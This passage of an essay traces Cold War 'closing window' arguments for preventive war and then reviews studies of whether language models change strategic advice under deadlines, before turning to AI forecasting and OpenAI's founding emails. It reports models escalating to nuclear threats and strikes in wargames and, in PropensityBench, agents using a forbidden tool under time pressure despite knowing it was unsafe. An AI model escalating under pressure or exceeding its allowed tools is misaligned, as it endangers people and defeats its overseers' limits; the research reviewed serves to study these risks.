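Similar ideas circulated in the US military. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a board that evaluated atomic tests in 1947 and urged the government to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs for President Truman's attention when they sent him the board's report. Truman later wrote in his memoirs that war doesn't prevent anything "except peace". In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could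 destroy five Soviet atomic sites in a week and wanted to do it "now before it's too late" (History News Network, *Quote of the Day*, 2006). The Air Force chief of staff removed Anderson from his post.

NSC-68, a strategy paper that Truman received in April 1950, also rejected a surprise attack. Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, thought the risk of war had grown considerably since the previous fall, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Trachtenberg (1999) explains in *Making Grand Strategy* that Nitze and his colleagues instead proposed to build such a large military advantage that the United States could force Soviet power back without firing a shot, and that Nitze was willing to run a higher risk of general war to do it. The buildup took about two years, by which time Truman was leaving office. By the end of 1954, Dwight Eisenhower's government had settled for defending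 what the West already held.

Trachtenberg draws there on his earlier essay "A 'Wasting Asset'", which showed that even top government officials worried about the closing window. In a 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. But the next year he told reporters he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed preventive war, and his government's formal policy soon ruled it out.

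Advocates of an early war were right that the window was closing. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, years before most American analysts expected. The case for war itself was much less persuasive. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, secret figures that few advocates of war knew. In 1949 a military study, the Harmon Report, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of the country's industry but might make its people more willing to fight. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) conceded that American superiority would never be greater, but pointed out that bombers could not find the weapons the Soviets had already hidden and that the Red Army could overrun Western Europe in the meantime.

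*Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes American restraint mainly to a moral aversion to starting wars, but doubts about the plan probably mattered too. NSC-68 gave both reasons, so it is hard to say whether morality alone would have been enough to restrain the United States if the generals could have promised a quick victory.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. The Gaither Report, which a panel of experts gave Eisenhower in November, warned that the United States was falling dangerously behind. By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, or by 1959 if Moscow made a crash effort. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

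*Are you really in a race?* quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who was an analyst at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. Ellsberg recalls that the analysts talked about nothing but the missile gap at lunch, and that he worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join the generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

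Satellite photographs helped end the scare in 1961. Ellsberg recalls that the new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, against about forty American ones. The declassified September estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still a small fraction of what the analysts had feared. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

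American analysts had mostly estimated what the Soviets could build and then assumed that they would build it. Ellsberg saw that the new figure also undermined the assumption about Soviet intentions. If Soviet leaders had wanted to disarm the United States, the years from 1959 to 1962 were their only chance, and they had let it pass. The Bulletin article notes that the Army and the Navy had disputed the high forecasts, but officials sidelined them. The overestimate was the second in a few years. In the mid-1950s, American estimates had credited the Soviets with hundreds of long-range bombers, but the Soviets had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all.

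The United States kept building missiles after the gap disappeared, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Historians disagree about why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, but many think he was trying to make up for the American lead. If so, the mistaken fear of a Soviet advantage helped to cause the crisis.

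### The window of vulnerability

The Soviet missiles that worried American analysts in the late 1970s were real. The Soviet Union was deploying 308 very large missiles, which NATO called the SS-18, with up to ten warheads each. Analysts feared that these would soon be accurate enough to destroy the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in their underground silos. Nitze, who had also helped write the Gaither Report, was again among those raising the alarm, and Ronald Reagan took up the issue in his 1980 campaign.

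Suppose one warhead has a 75% chance of destroying a silo and the attacker aims two at each. The chance that a silo survives both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Around 60 of the 1,000 missiles would be left, and the attacker would have used only 2,000 of about 3,000 warheads. American submarines could still retaliate, but their missiles at the time were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities and other soft targets. Nitze and others feared that a president would surrender rather than begin an exchange of attacks on cities.

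Jimmy Carter's government planned to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviets would not know where to aim. Reagan dropped that plan, Congress rejected his alternative, and in January 1983 he appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. The commission reported in April that American missile silos were vulnerable on their own, but that the Soviets could not easily exploit this without exposing themselves to retaliation from the rest of the force.

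Much of its reply concerned timing. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit American bomber bases within about 15 minutes, while the accurate Soviet land-based missiles needed about 30 minutes to reach American silos. If the Soviets launched everything at once, the United States would have about 15 minutes after the bomber bases were hit to fire the missiles in its silos. If they delayed the submarine attack so that everything arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off. American submarines at sea would survive in either case, and they carried about half of the country's strategic warheads.

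The commission still recommended putting 100 MX missiles in the same vulnerable silos, partly to show resolve. It also proposed a small missile with a single warhead, because an attacker who uses two warheads to destroy one gains nothing. Congress funded only 50 MX missiles in silos, and the small missile never entered service. The United States therefore left its silos about as exposed as before, and no attack came. In 2008 the researcher Pavel Podvig concluded from Soviet documents that Soviet missiles of that period had been less accurate than American analysts believed. The commission did not know this, and its argument did not depend on it.

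### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis had a much shorter and more definite window for action. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some would be ready to fire within days, and an air strike would be safest before then. On the first day, his advisers mostly discussed different kinds of air strike, and Kennedy said they were certainly going to take out the missiles.

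The Soviets did not know that Kennedy had found their missiles in Cuba, so he could keep the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. During that time, they considered a naval blockade more seriously, and Air Force officers admitted that they could not promise to destroy every missile. On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade, which applied pressure without killing anyone and left him free to order a strike later. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. That December he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to decide within the first 24 hours.

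By waiting, Kennedy lost the chance to strike before the medium-range missile sites were ready. The CIA judged by the end of the crisis that all of them were operational. But he had gained other options and avoided a danger he did not know about. The Soviets had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, along with short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion. Americans learned the full extent of this only about thirty years later.

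Both governments drew back somewhat afterward. The United States later sought limits on strategic arsenals and treaties against nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Khrushchev's government was sobered too, and in 1963 it reminded the Chinese Communists that "the atomic bomb does not respect the class principle" (encyclopedia article, *Arms Control*).

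### How fear of an attack can cause one

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack could lead two governments into a war that neither wants. In his example, a homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner, knowing this, has a reason to shoot first.

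Suppose each of two countries loses nothing if there is peace, 40 if it strikes first, and 100 if its rival strikes first. A country that thinks its rival will attack with probability *p* expects to lose 100*p* by waiting, so striking first is better only when *p* is above 40%.

Now suppose the country thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has already decided to attack. That alone is not enough to justify striking. But the country also thinks that a rival that wants peace has a 20% chance of attacking out of fear. The total probability of an attack is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44, which is above the threshold. The country attacks, although it would have waited if it had been sure that a peaceful rival would stay calm. If the rival can follow this reasoning, it has good reason to fear an attack.

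| Forces on both sides | Cost of striking first | Cost if the rival strikes first | Striking is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to destroy in a surprise attack | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Mostly able to survive one | 90 | 100 | 90% |

Forces that can survive an attack, such as missile submarines at sea, let the victim retaliate with most of its weapons. Striking first is then almost as bad as being struck first, and a 44% fear of attack is nowhere near enough to justify it. Survivable forces also give leaders more time. A president who will lose the missiles on the ground within half an hour has to decide whether a warning is real before anything explodes, but one whose submarines will survive can wait and find out. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into the system. Officers checked the radars and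 satellites within minutes and found nothing, but a government that felt obliged to fire at once might not have finished checking.

Direct communication can lower the 20% in the example, the chance that a peaceful rival attacks out of fear. During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and he broadcast his final acceptance on the radio to save time. The two governments set up a direct link, the "hotline", in 1963. It lets a leader explain an accident before the other side responds. A government planning an attack could also send reassuring messages, so a hotline helps most when neither side wants a war and both have some independent way to check what they are told.

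### Did the urgency do any good?

Nuclear strategists can fairly object that the United States might not have built those survivable forces so soon without the scares. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that in the late 1940s Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington was already calling for a retaliatory force that could survive an initial atomic attack. Congress and the Pentagon did far more to build one after Sputnik. The Navy sped up work on its Polaris missile submarines, and the first went on patrol in November 1960, well ahead of the original schedule. The government also hurried to develop the spy satellites that later disproved the missile gap.

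The case for urgency was stronger for some weapons than for others. The early Atlas missiles stood in the open or in lightly protected shelters and had to be fueled before launch, so in a crisis commanders would have felt pressure to use them before they lost them. The Bulletin article blames the rush for ICBMs for the few minutes a president now has to respond to a warning. Polaris reduced the pressure to launch early because its submarines could survive an attack. Those submarines would have been useful whether the Soviets had four missiles or four hundred, while the case for matching hundreds of Soviet ICBMs depended on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Urgency does the least harm when it speeds up measures that would be worth having even if the alarm proved false.

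### Restraint and luck

The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange partly because of luck, so that outcome does not by itself show that the advocates of preventive war were wrong. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to surface. Its captain did not know whether war had begun, and he reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

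Survival is also weak evidence of how large the risk was. If the chance of nuclear war was 0.1% a year, the probability of getting through forty years without one was 96%. If the chance was 2% a year, the probability was still 45%. Avoiding nuclear war was therefore only about twice as likely under the low risk as under the high one.

This makes Russell's argument look less foolish. Suppose an early war would have killed 10 million people and a later one, with full arsenals, 200 million. Counting only deaths, the early war would have been worth fighting if it lowered the chance of the later one by more than 5 percentage points. But it might not have lowered that chance at all. To prevent the later war, the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt, and other countries would have learned that they needed nuclear weapons of their own. The early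 war would also have killed millions of people for certain to prevent a war that might never come. Truman and Eisenhower could see these objections at the time, and the objections would have been just as sound if the crisis of 1962 had ended in war.

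## Do language models also change their advice under a deadline?

Generals, diplomats and scientists told Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy that windows of opportunity were closing. Leaders today may also hear this, at least indirectly, from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models can still shape the assessments and options those humans receive, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They cite the US military's AI platform GenAI.mil, announced in December 2025, and a Washington Post report from March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran.

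An official who feels hurried might ask a model for a calmer second opinion. If the model's advice also shifts when the question mentions a deadline, that advice could be distorted in the same way as the official's own judgment, or in a different way.

### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

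The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to full strategic nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

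GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median score of its most forceful action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 (a level above threatening the rival's cities) in deadline games. It reached the level Payne classifies as tactical nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and all deadline games. That measure also counts some higher-scoring threats, so it may overstate how often GPT-5.2 fired a nuclear weapon. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game.

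| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games a model played against itself. On average, deadlines raised GPT-5.2's actions to roughly the level the other two models always played at. Its rivals did not always anticipate the change. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

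GPT-5.2 twice reached full strategic nuclear war, both times by accident. To imitate accidents and miscommunication, the simulation gave every nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, also in a deadline game. GPT-5.2's two outcomes therefore don't show that it was willing to start an all-out war. This is less reassuring about its value as an adviser, because a leader who followed its advice would have been one accident away from all-out war.

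### Was the escalation a mistake?

Escalating at the end often made sense under the rules of the game. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Like a player on the final turn of the extinction gambling task, it had almost nothing to lose, because nothing that happened afterward counted in the game. A real country that lost a mining concession would still have cities and people to protect.

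The deadlines were also real, since the games ended when the models had been told they would. Payne's results therefore show that GPT-5.2 responded strongly to a true last chance in a game that rewarded winning, but not whether it would believe a false claim of one.

In another deadline game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but it still chose extreme actions in that scenario. A model can evidently describe a bias without correcting for it, so a warning in its answer doesn't prove that its advice accounts for the bias.

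### How much did the deadline itself matter?

Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that the government's survival was at stake and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 to 725 in the mineral contest, which had a deadline but no threat to national survival, and at 725 to 1,000 in the other deadline scenarios. The alarming stories may therefore have added to the deadlines' effect, though GPT-5.2 played only two games of each scenario.

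Some of the open-ended games also used last-chance language, such as "this is your moment" for a rising power to challenge the leading one, but GPT-5.2 never went above 450 in them. All the models were also told that an open-ended game would stop after 40 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even though one of them was slowly losing. A known final turn was not enough by itself to make GPT-5.2 escalate. Escalation may also have required an aggressive opponent, or a scenario in which losing at the deadline meant losing everything.

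The mix of opponents also differed. GPT-5.2 faced Gemini once in the open-ended games and five times under a deadline. But against Claude alone, it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines, so easier opponents can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 played only twelve games, winning six and losing six. If deadlines had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as wide as the one in the table about 6% of the time. The developers have since replaced these models, and nobody knows whether the newer ones behave the same way.

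Jensen and colleagues tested the alarming language separately from any deadline. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis, and eight models answered each version of every question five times. Some versions of the escalation questions added a sentence saying the state's survival was in danger and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek changed the most, choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8.3 percentage points more often. GPT-5.2 did so 4.2 points more often, and five of the eight models showed no clear change in either version.

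Existential language had only a modest effect on GPT-5.2 when it answered a single question outside a game. This makes it less likely that the language alone caused the transformation Payne saw, but the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the rest to the deadline.

Other details mattered more than the added sentences. Across all the models, 31% of answers were nuclear when North Korea was in charge, compared with 10% when the United States was. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official who asked once with a deadline and once without could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the deadline.

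### The same last chance in another language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) put nine models in the final round of a ten-round game. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would guarantee victory without risk of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

Every decision came in the last round, so the study can't isolate the effect of a last chance, but it does show that models can respond to the same one very differently. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing badly, but never when the sides were level or its own was ahead. This fits the pattern Payne describes, in which a model abandons restraint only when defeat is certain. GPT-5.2, the model that led him to that explanation, launched in every English run of Touchent's game, even when it was already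 winning comfortably. Its restraint in the open-ended crises may have depended on the risk of retaliation as well as on having more time.

Language made a large difference to some models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to write its analysis in. It launched in 37% of runs when told to use Japanese, but telling it to use English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, a bigger change than any that Jensen and colleagues got by adding a threat to national survival. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

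### Tests that isolate time

The cleanest test of deadline information is *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026). The researchers had two copies of a model negotiate job terms, such as salary and vacation, with a limit of four to six minutes. In one condition, they told the models the limit only at the start. In the other, they also gave the remaining time at every turn. For one version of GPT-5.1, these updates raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. The offers were about as good in both conditions, but the models accepted them much more readily with the updates.

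Replacing the countdown with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and the model should "act with urgency" produced even more deals. The reminder appeared at every turn, so the model couldn't use it to work out how much time was left. The reminder helped in this task because the model would otherwise have run out of time. But a model that hurries whenever someone tells it to could also hurry unnecessarily.

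Time pressure led to agreement here but escalation in Payne's games, so deadlines don't always make language models more aggressive. In both cases, the models did more of whatever would prevent a loss when time ran out, which meant signing a contract here and gaining territory in Payne's games. The effect also varied between models. Only five of the ten versions that Sehgal and colleagues tested closed significantly more deals with a countdown, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed hardly any with or without one.

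An earlier paper, Payne and Alloui-Cros's *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied the chance that each round would be the last. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other got nothing. Suppose the other player cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, always cooperating earns about 30 points on average and always defecting earns about 14. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3.

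When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's model almost always defected, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini nearly always cooperated and did badly. GPT-4o mini thus reacted too little to the approaching end of the game, unlike GPT-5.2 in the nuclear crises. An organization that has tested one model can't assume the same company's next model will react to a deadline in the same way.

Models that can act on their own may also break rules to meet a deadline. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task, a safe tool that always failed and a forbidden tool that worked. The models then received increasingly insistent messages that applied one of six kinds of pressure. For time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. All six made models more likely to use the forbidden tool. Averaged over the models and kinds of pressure,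 the models used it in 46.9% of cases by the end, although they almost always recognized that it was unsafe.

The time messages also mentioned closer monitoring and worse consequences for delay, so the experiment did not test the effect of a deadline alone. The score counted even a single use of the forbidden tool at any point, so part of the increase may come from the models having more chances to use it.

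A real deadline can also make advice worse without affecting a model's judgment. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared quick answers with slower, more carefully reasoned ones. With a 60-second limit, the slower answers were clearly more useful. With a 2.1-second limit, that advantage almost disappeared because nearly half of the slower answers arrived too late. This delay matters for a missile warning, but hardly at all for a government with two years to decide on an AI program.

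### Models as advisers, and as stand-ins for people

These studies are good evidence that information about time can change what some models recommend, sometimes greatly. The evidence that a false last-chance claim would distort a model's strategic advice is much weaker, because none of the studies gave a model the same policy file with and without such a claim and compared its estimates of whether the plan would work. That test would apply the earlier example of two officials to models, and it would cost little to run. Researchers would need to ask each question many times and keep the rest of the wording fixed, because unrelated changes in wording can also affect the advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, found that restating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the category of advice in 32.4% of their comparisons.

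Even a clear result would not show how people behave. Models learn from human writing, including a great deal of Cold War strategy, so a model that warns of a closing window of opportunity may be reproducing the arguments of Nitze or Moltke without facing any of the pressures they felt. None of the three models in Payne's games chose even a symbolic concession, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both made real ones in 1962. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players to compare with the models.

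The human experiments are an equally poor guide to models. A one-second limit gives a student less time to think, but the word "urgent" usually doesn't reduce a model's computing time. If the model's advice changes, the cause is the wording or what it implies about the situation. Officials can check for this by removing the claim of urgency and asking again in a new conversation, where the model won't remember it. They can't do the same with a human adviser who has already heard the claim.

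## Do AI strategy decisions show these biases?

Researchers can't rerun the founding of OpenAI with and without a deadline, the way they can with a question to a language model, so the evidence from real AI strategy consists of what people forecast, wrote and did. That record should show signs of overconfidence, centralization and neglect of option value if these biases are present. But self-interest and honest concern can produce similar signs, so each one needs to be checked against the best explanation that doesn't involve bias.

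### The record of AI forecasts

If believing that time to act is running out makes people overconfident, we would expect those who call for urgency to have overestimated how fast AI would progress. Some of them did, but prominent skeptics underestimated it by at least as much.

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that AI models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The first forecast has held up well for writing and coding, and the second is not yet due. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was right about the direction but too early on the date. Fifteen months later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies.

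Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might outperform the best human programmers by March 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year. Kokotajlo's central estimate at the time was 2028, and by November 2025 it was "around 2030". When the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

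Progress then sped up. In the scenario, AI assistance makes the leading company's research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The two measures aren't identical, but events are now fairly close to the scenario's pace, which Kokotajlo had come to think was too fast. The scenario was less accurate about politics. It had Beijing nationalizing AI research and gathering chips at one enormous site from mid-2026, but no such drive has appeared.

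Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and leading skeptic of language models, erred the other way. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes a draft he wrote in the summer of 2025, which said that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He saw no evidence that models could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work, and he struggled to name a field where they acted on their own. Both statements now look wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though using it would take impractical amounts of computing power. Marcus could still be right to doubt that developers would fix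 every weakness on a long list within 24 to 36 months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that AGI was not around the corner, mainly because models could not learn on the job as people do. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. His change of mind does not prove that his earlier forecast was too slow, and the new one could turn out to be too fast.

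| Forecaster | Forecast | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Models outpace many graduates by 2025–26; AGI plausible by 2027 | First part largely right, second not due |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI greatly speeds up AI research during 2026 | Behind in 2025, then close |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | China centralizes AI research from mid-2026 | Has not happened |
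| Marcus, summer 2025 | AGI within two to three years is not credible | Not due, but he underrated models' abilities |
| Patel, early 2026 | Superintelligence is most of a decade away | Withdrawn by Patel as too slow |

These people gave too few dated probabilities for anyone to measure their calibration. The closest evidence is a bet from December 2024, in which Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, staked $20,000 against $2,000 from Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. He may have been less sure than that, because the money goes to charity. A single bet also can't show whether anyone is well calibrated.

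Advocates of urgency have predicted the speed of AI progress no worse than skeptics have. They tended to expect developments too early, but someone who ignored them in 2025 would have been less prepared for 2026 than someone who believed them.

### Right about AI, wrong about the plan?

An accurate forecast of AI progress doesn't show that the forecaster's strategy is sound. Suppose a plan to gain time for safety by racing works only if four things happen: AI advances as fast as expected (an 80% chance), the leading country keeps its lead (50%), it spends that lead on safety (50%), and its rival doesn't sabotage the project first (80%). If each figure assumes the earlier conditions hold, the plan has a 16% chance of working. If AI does advance as fast as expected, that chance rises only to 20%.

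The American lead over China looks like the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's plan so far. He hoped for a lead of about two years, but Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Chinese models as still closing the gap. Aschenbrenner can reply that his plan required much tighter security, so nobody has really tried it. The ban proposed by the stopping camp is just as untested. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about the danger and wrong that governments would keep to a ban.

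Their tone may also be confident because people who write to change policy often leave out doubts they would admit in private. The dates in *AI 2027* were earlier than Kokotajlo's own central estimate, so some readers probably ended up more certain than he was.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Aggressive near-term safety requirements depend on AGI being close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being distant. Government expertise in testing AI systems would be useful either way. An accurate forecast is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recommending a good policy.

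### OpenAI's founding emails

People are less likely to exaggerate for effect in private messages. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, and they begin with something close to a last-chance claim. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

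A month later, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed. He and Altman wanted to spread the benefits of AI widely and feared that Google's DeepMind would end up controlling it, yet their plan left the hardest decisions to those five people.

The conflict became explicit in 2017, when the founders realized they would need far more money and discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the CEO role. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, objected that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, whether by its own leaders or DeepMind's. Musk withdrew from the talks and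 left the board in early 2018.

Most of this has an ordinary explanation. Musk was the largest donor, and people who fund a risky company usually want to control it. A five-member board is normal for a charity. The emails aren't enough to tell whether Musk would have asked for less if DeepMind had not existed. The fear of a rival did not prevent dissent, since Sutskever and Brockman cited it in the emails when they argued against giving one person control.

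The clearest example of overconfidence in the correspondence is Musk's forecast for OpenAI. In December 2018, he put its chance of being relevant beside DeepMind at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI got $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, to be spent over several years, and released ChatGPT in 2022. Its resources did change, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong. But he was wrong that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately, and an estimate of exactly zero didn't allow for that error.

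### Proposals for a single AGI project

Several proposals since then have called for centralization on a much larger scale. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner expected the government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Some people who fear superintelligence have also wanted a single project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

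The best argument for a single project is security. Every additional laboratory has networks, employees and suppliers that spies can target, and nobody can take back a stolen model. Centralization could therefore preserve an option that a theft would destroy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, concluded that companies could not yet withstand the most capable state hackers and would need help from national security agencies. Anthropic, which prides itself on caution, provided some evidence of the problem in late 2026. The Straits Times reports that it moved more staff to security work, and they found and fixed over 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Many were probably minor.

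Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons for such a project also make it dangerous. Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn that it would give China a reason to attack first, and that success could leave the US government with more power than Congress or the courts could check. They also expect rushing to make loss of control more likely. They conclude that the US and China face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's modified payoff table.

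Their argument is strongest if both governments take superintelligence seriously. If Chinese leaders don't, they are less likely to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to hurry.

Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, considered the narrower choice between one Western project and several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might see it as a bid for dominance and speed up. A single project could be better protected, but it would also attract more determined spies, as the Manhattan Project did. It was clearer that a merger would concentrate power, because competing companies limit one another and customers and governments can go elsewhere. The researchers tentatively opposed centralization, mostly for that reason.

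No government has yet created such a project. The White House compared its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but the program links government laboratories, data and computers for scientific research and leaves the AI companies in private hands. The US government has gained control of AI in smaller steps. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities.

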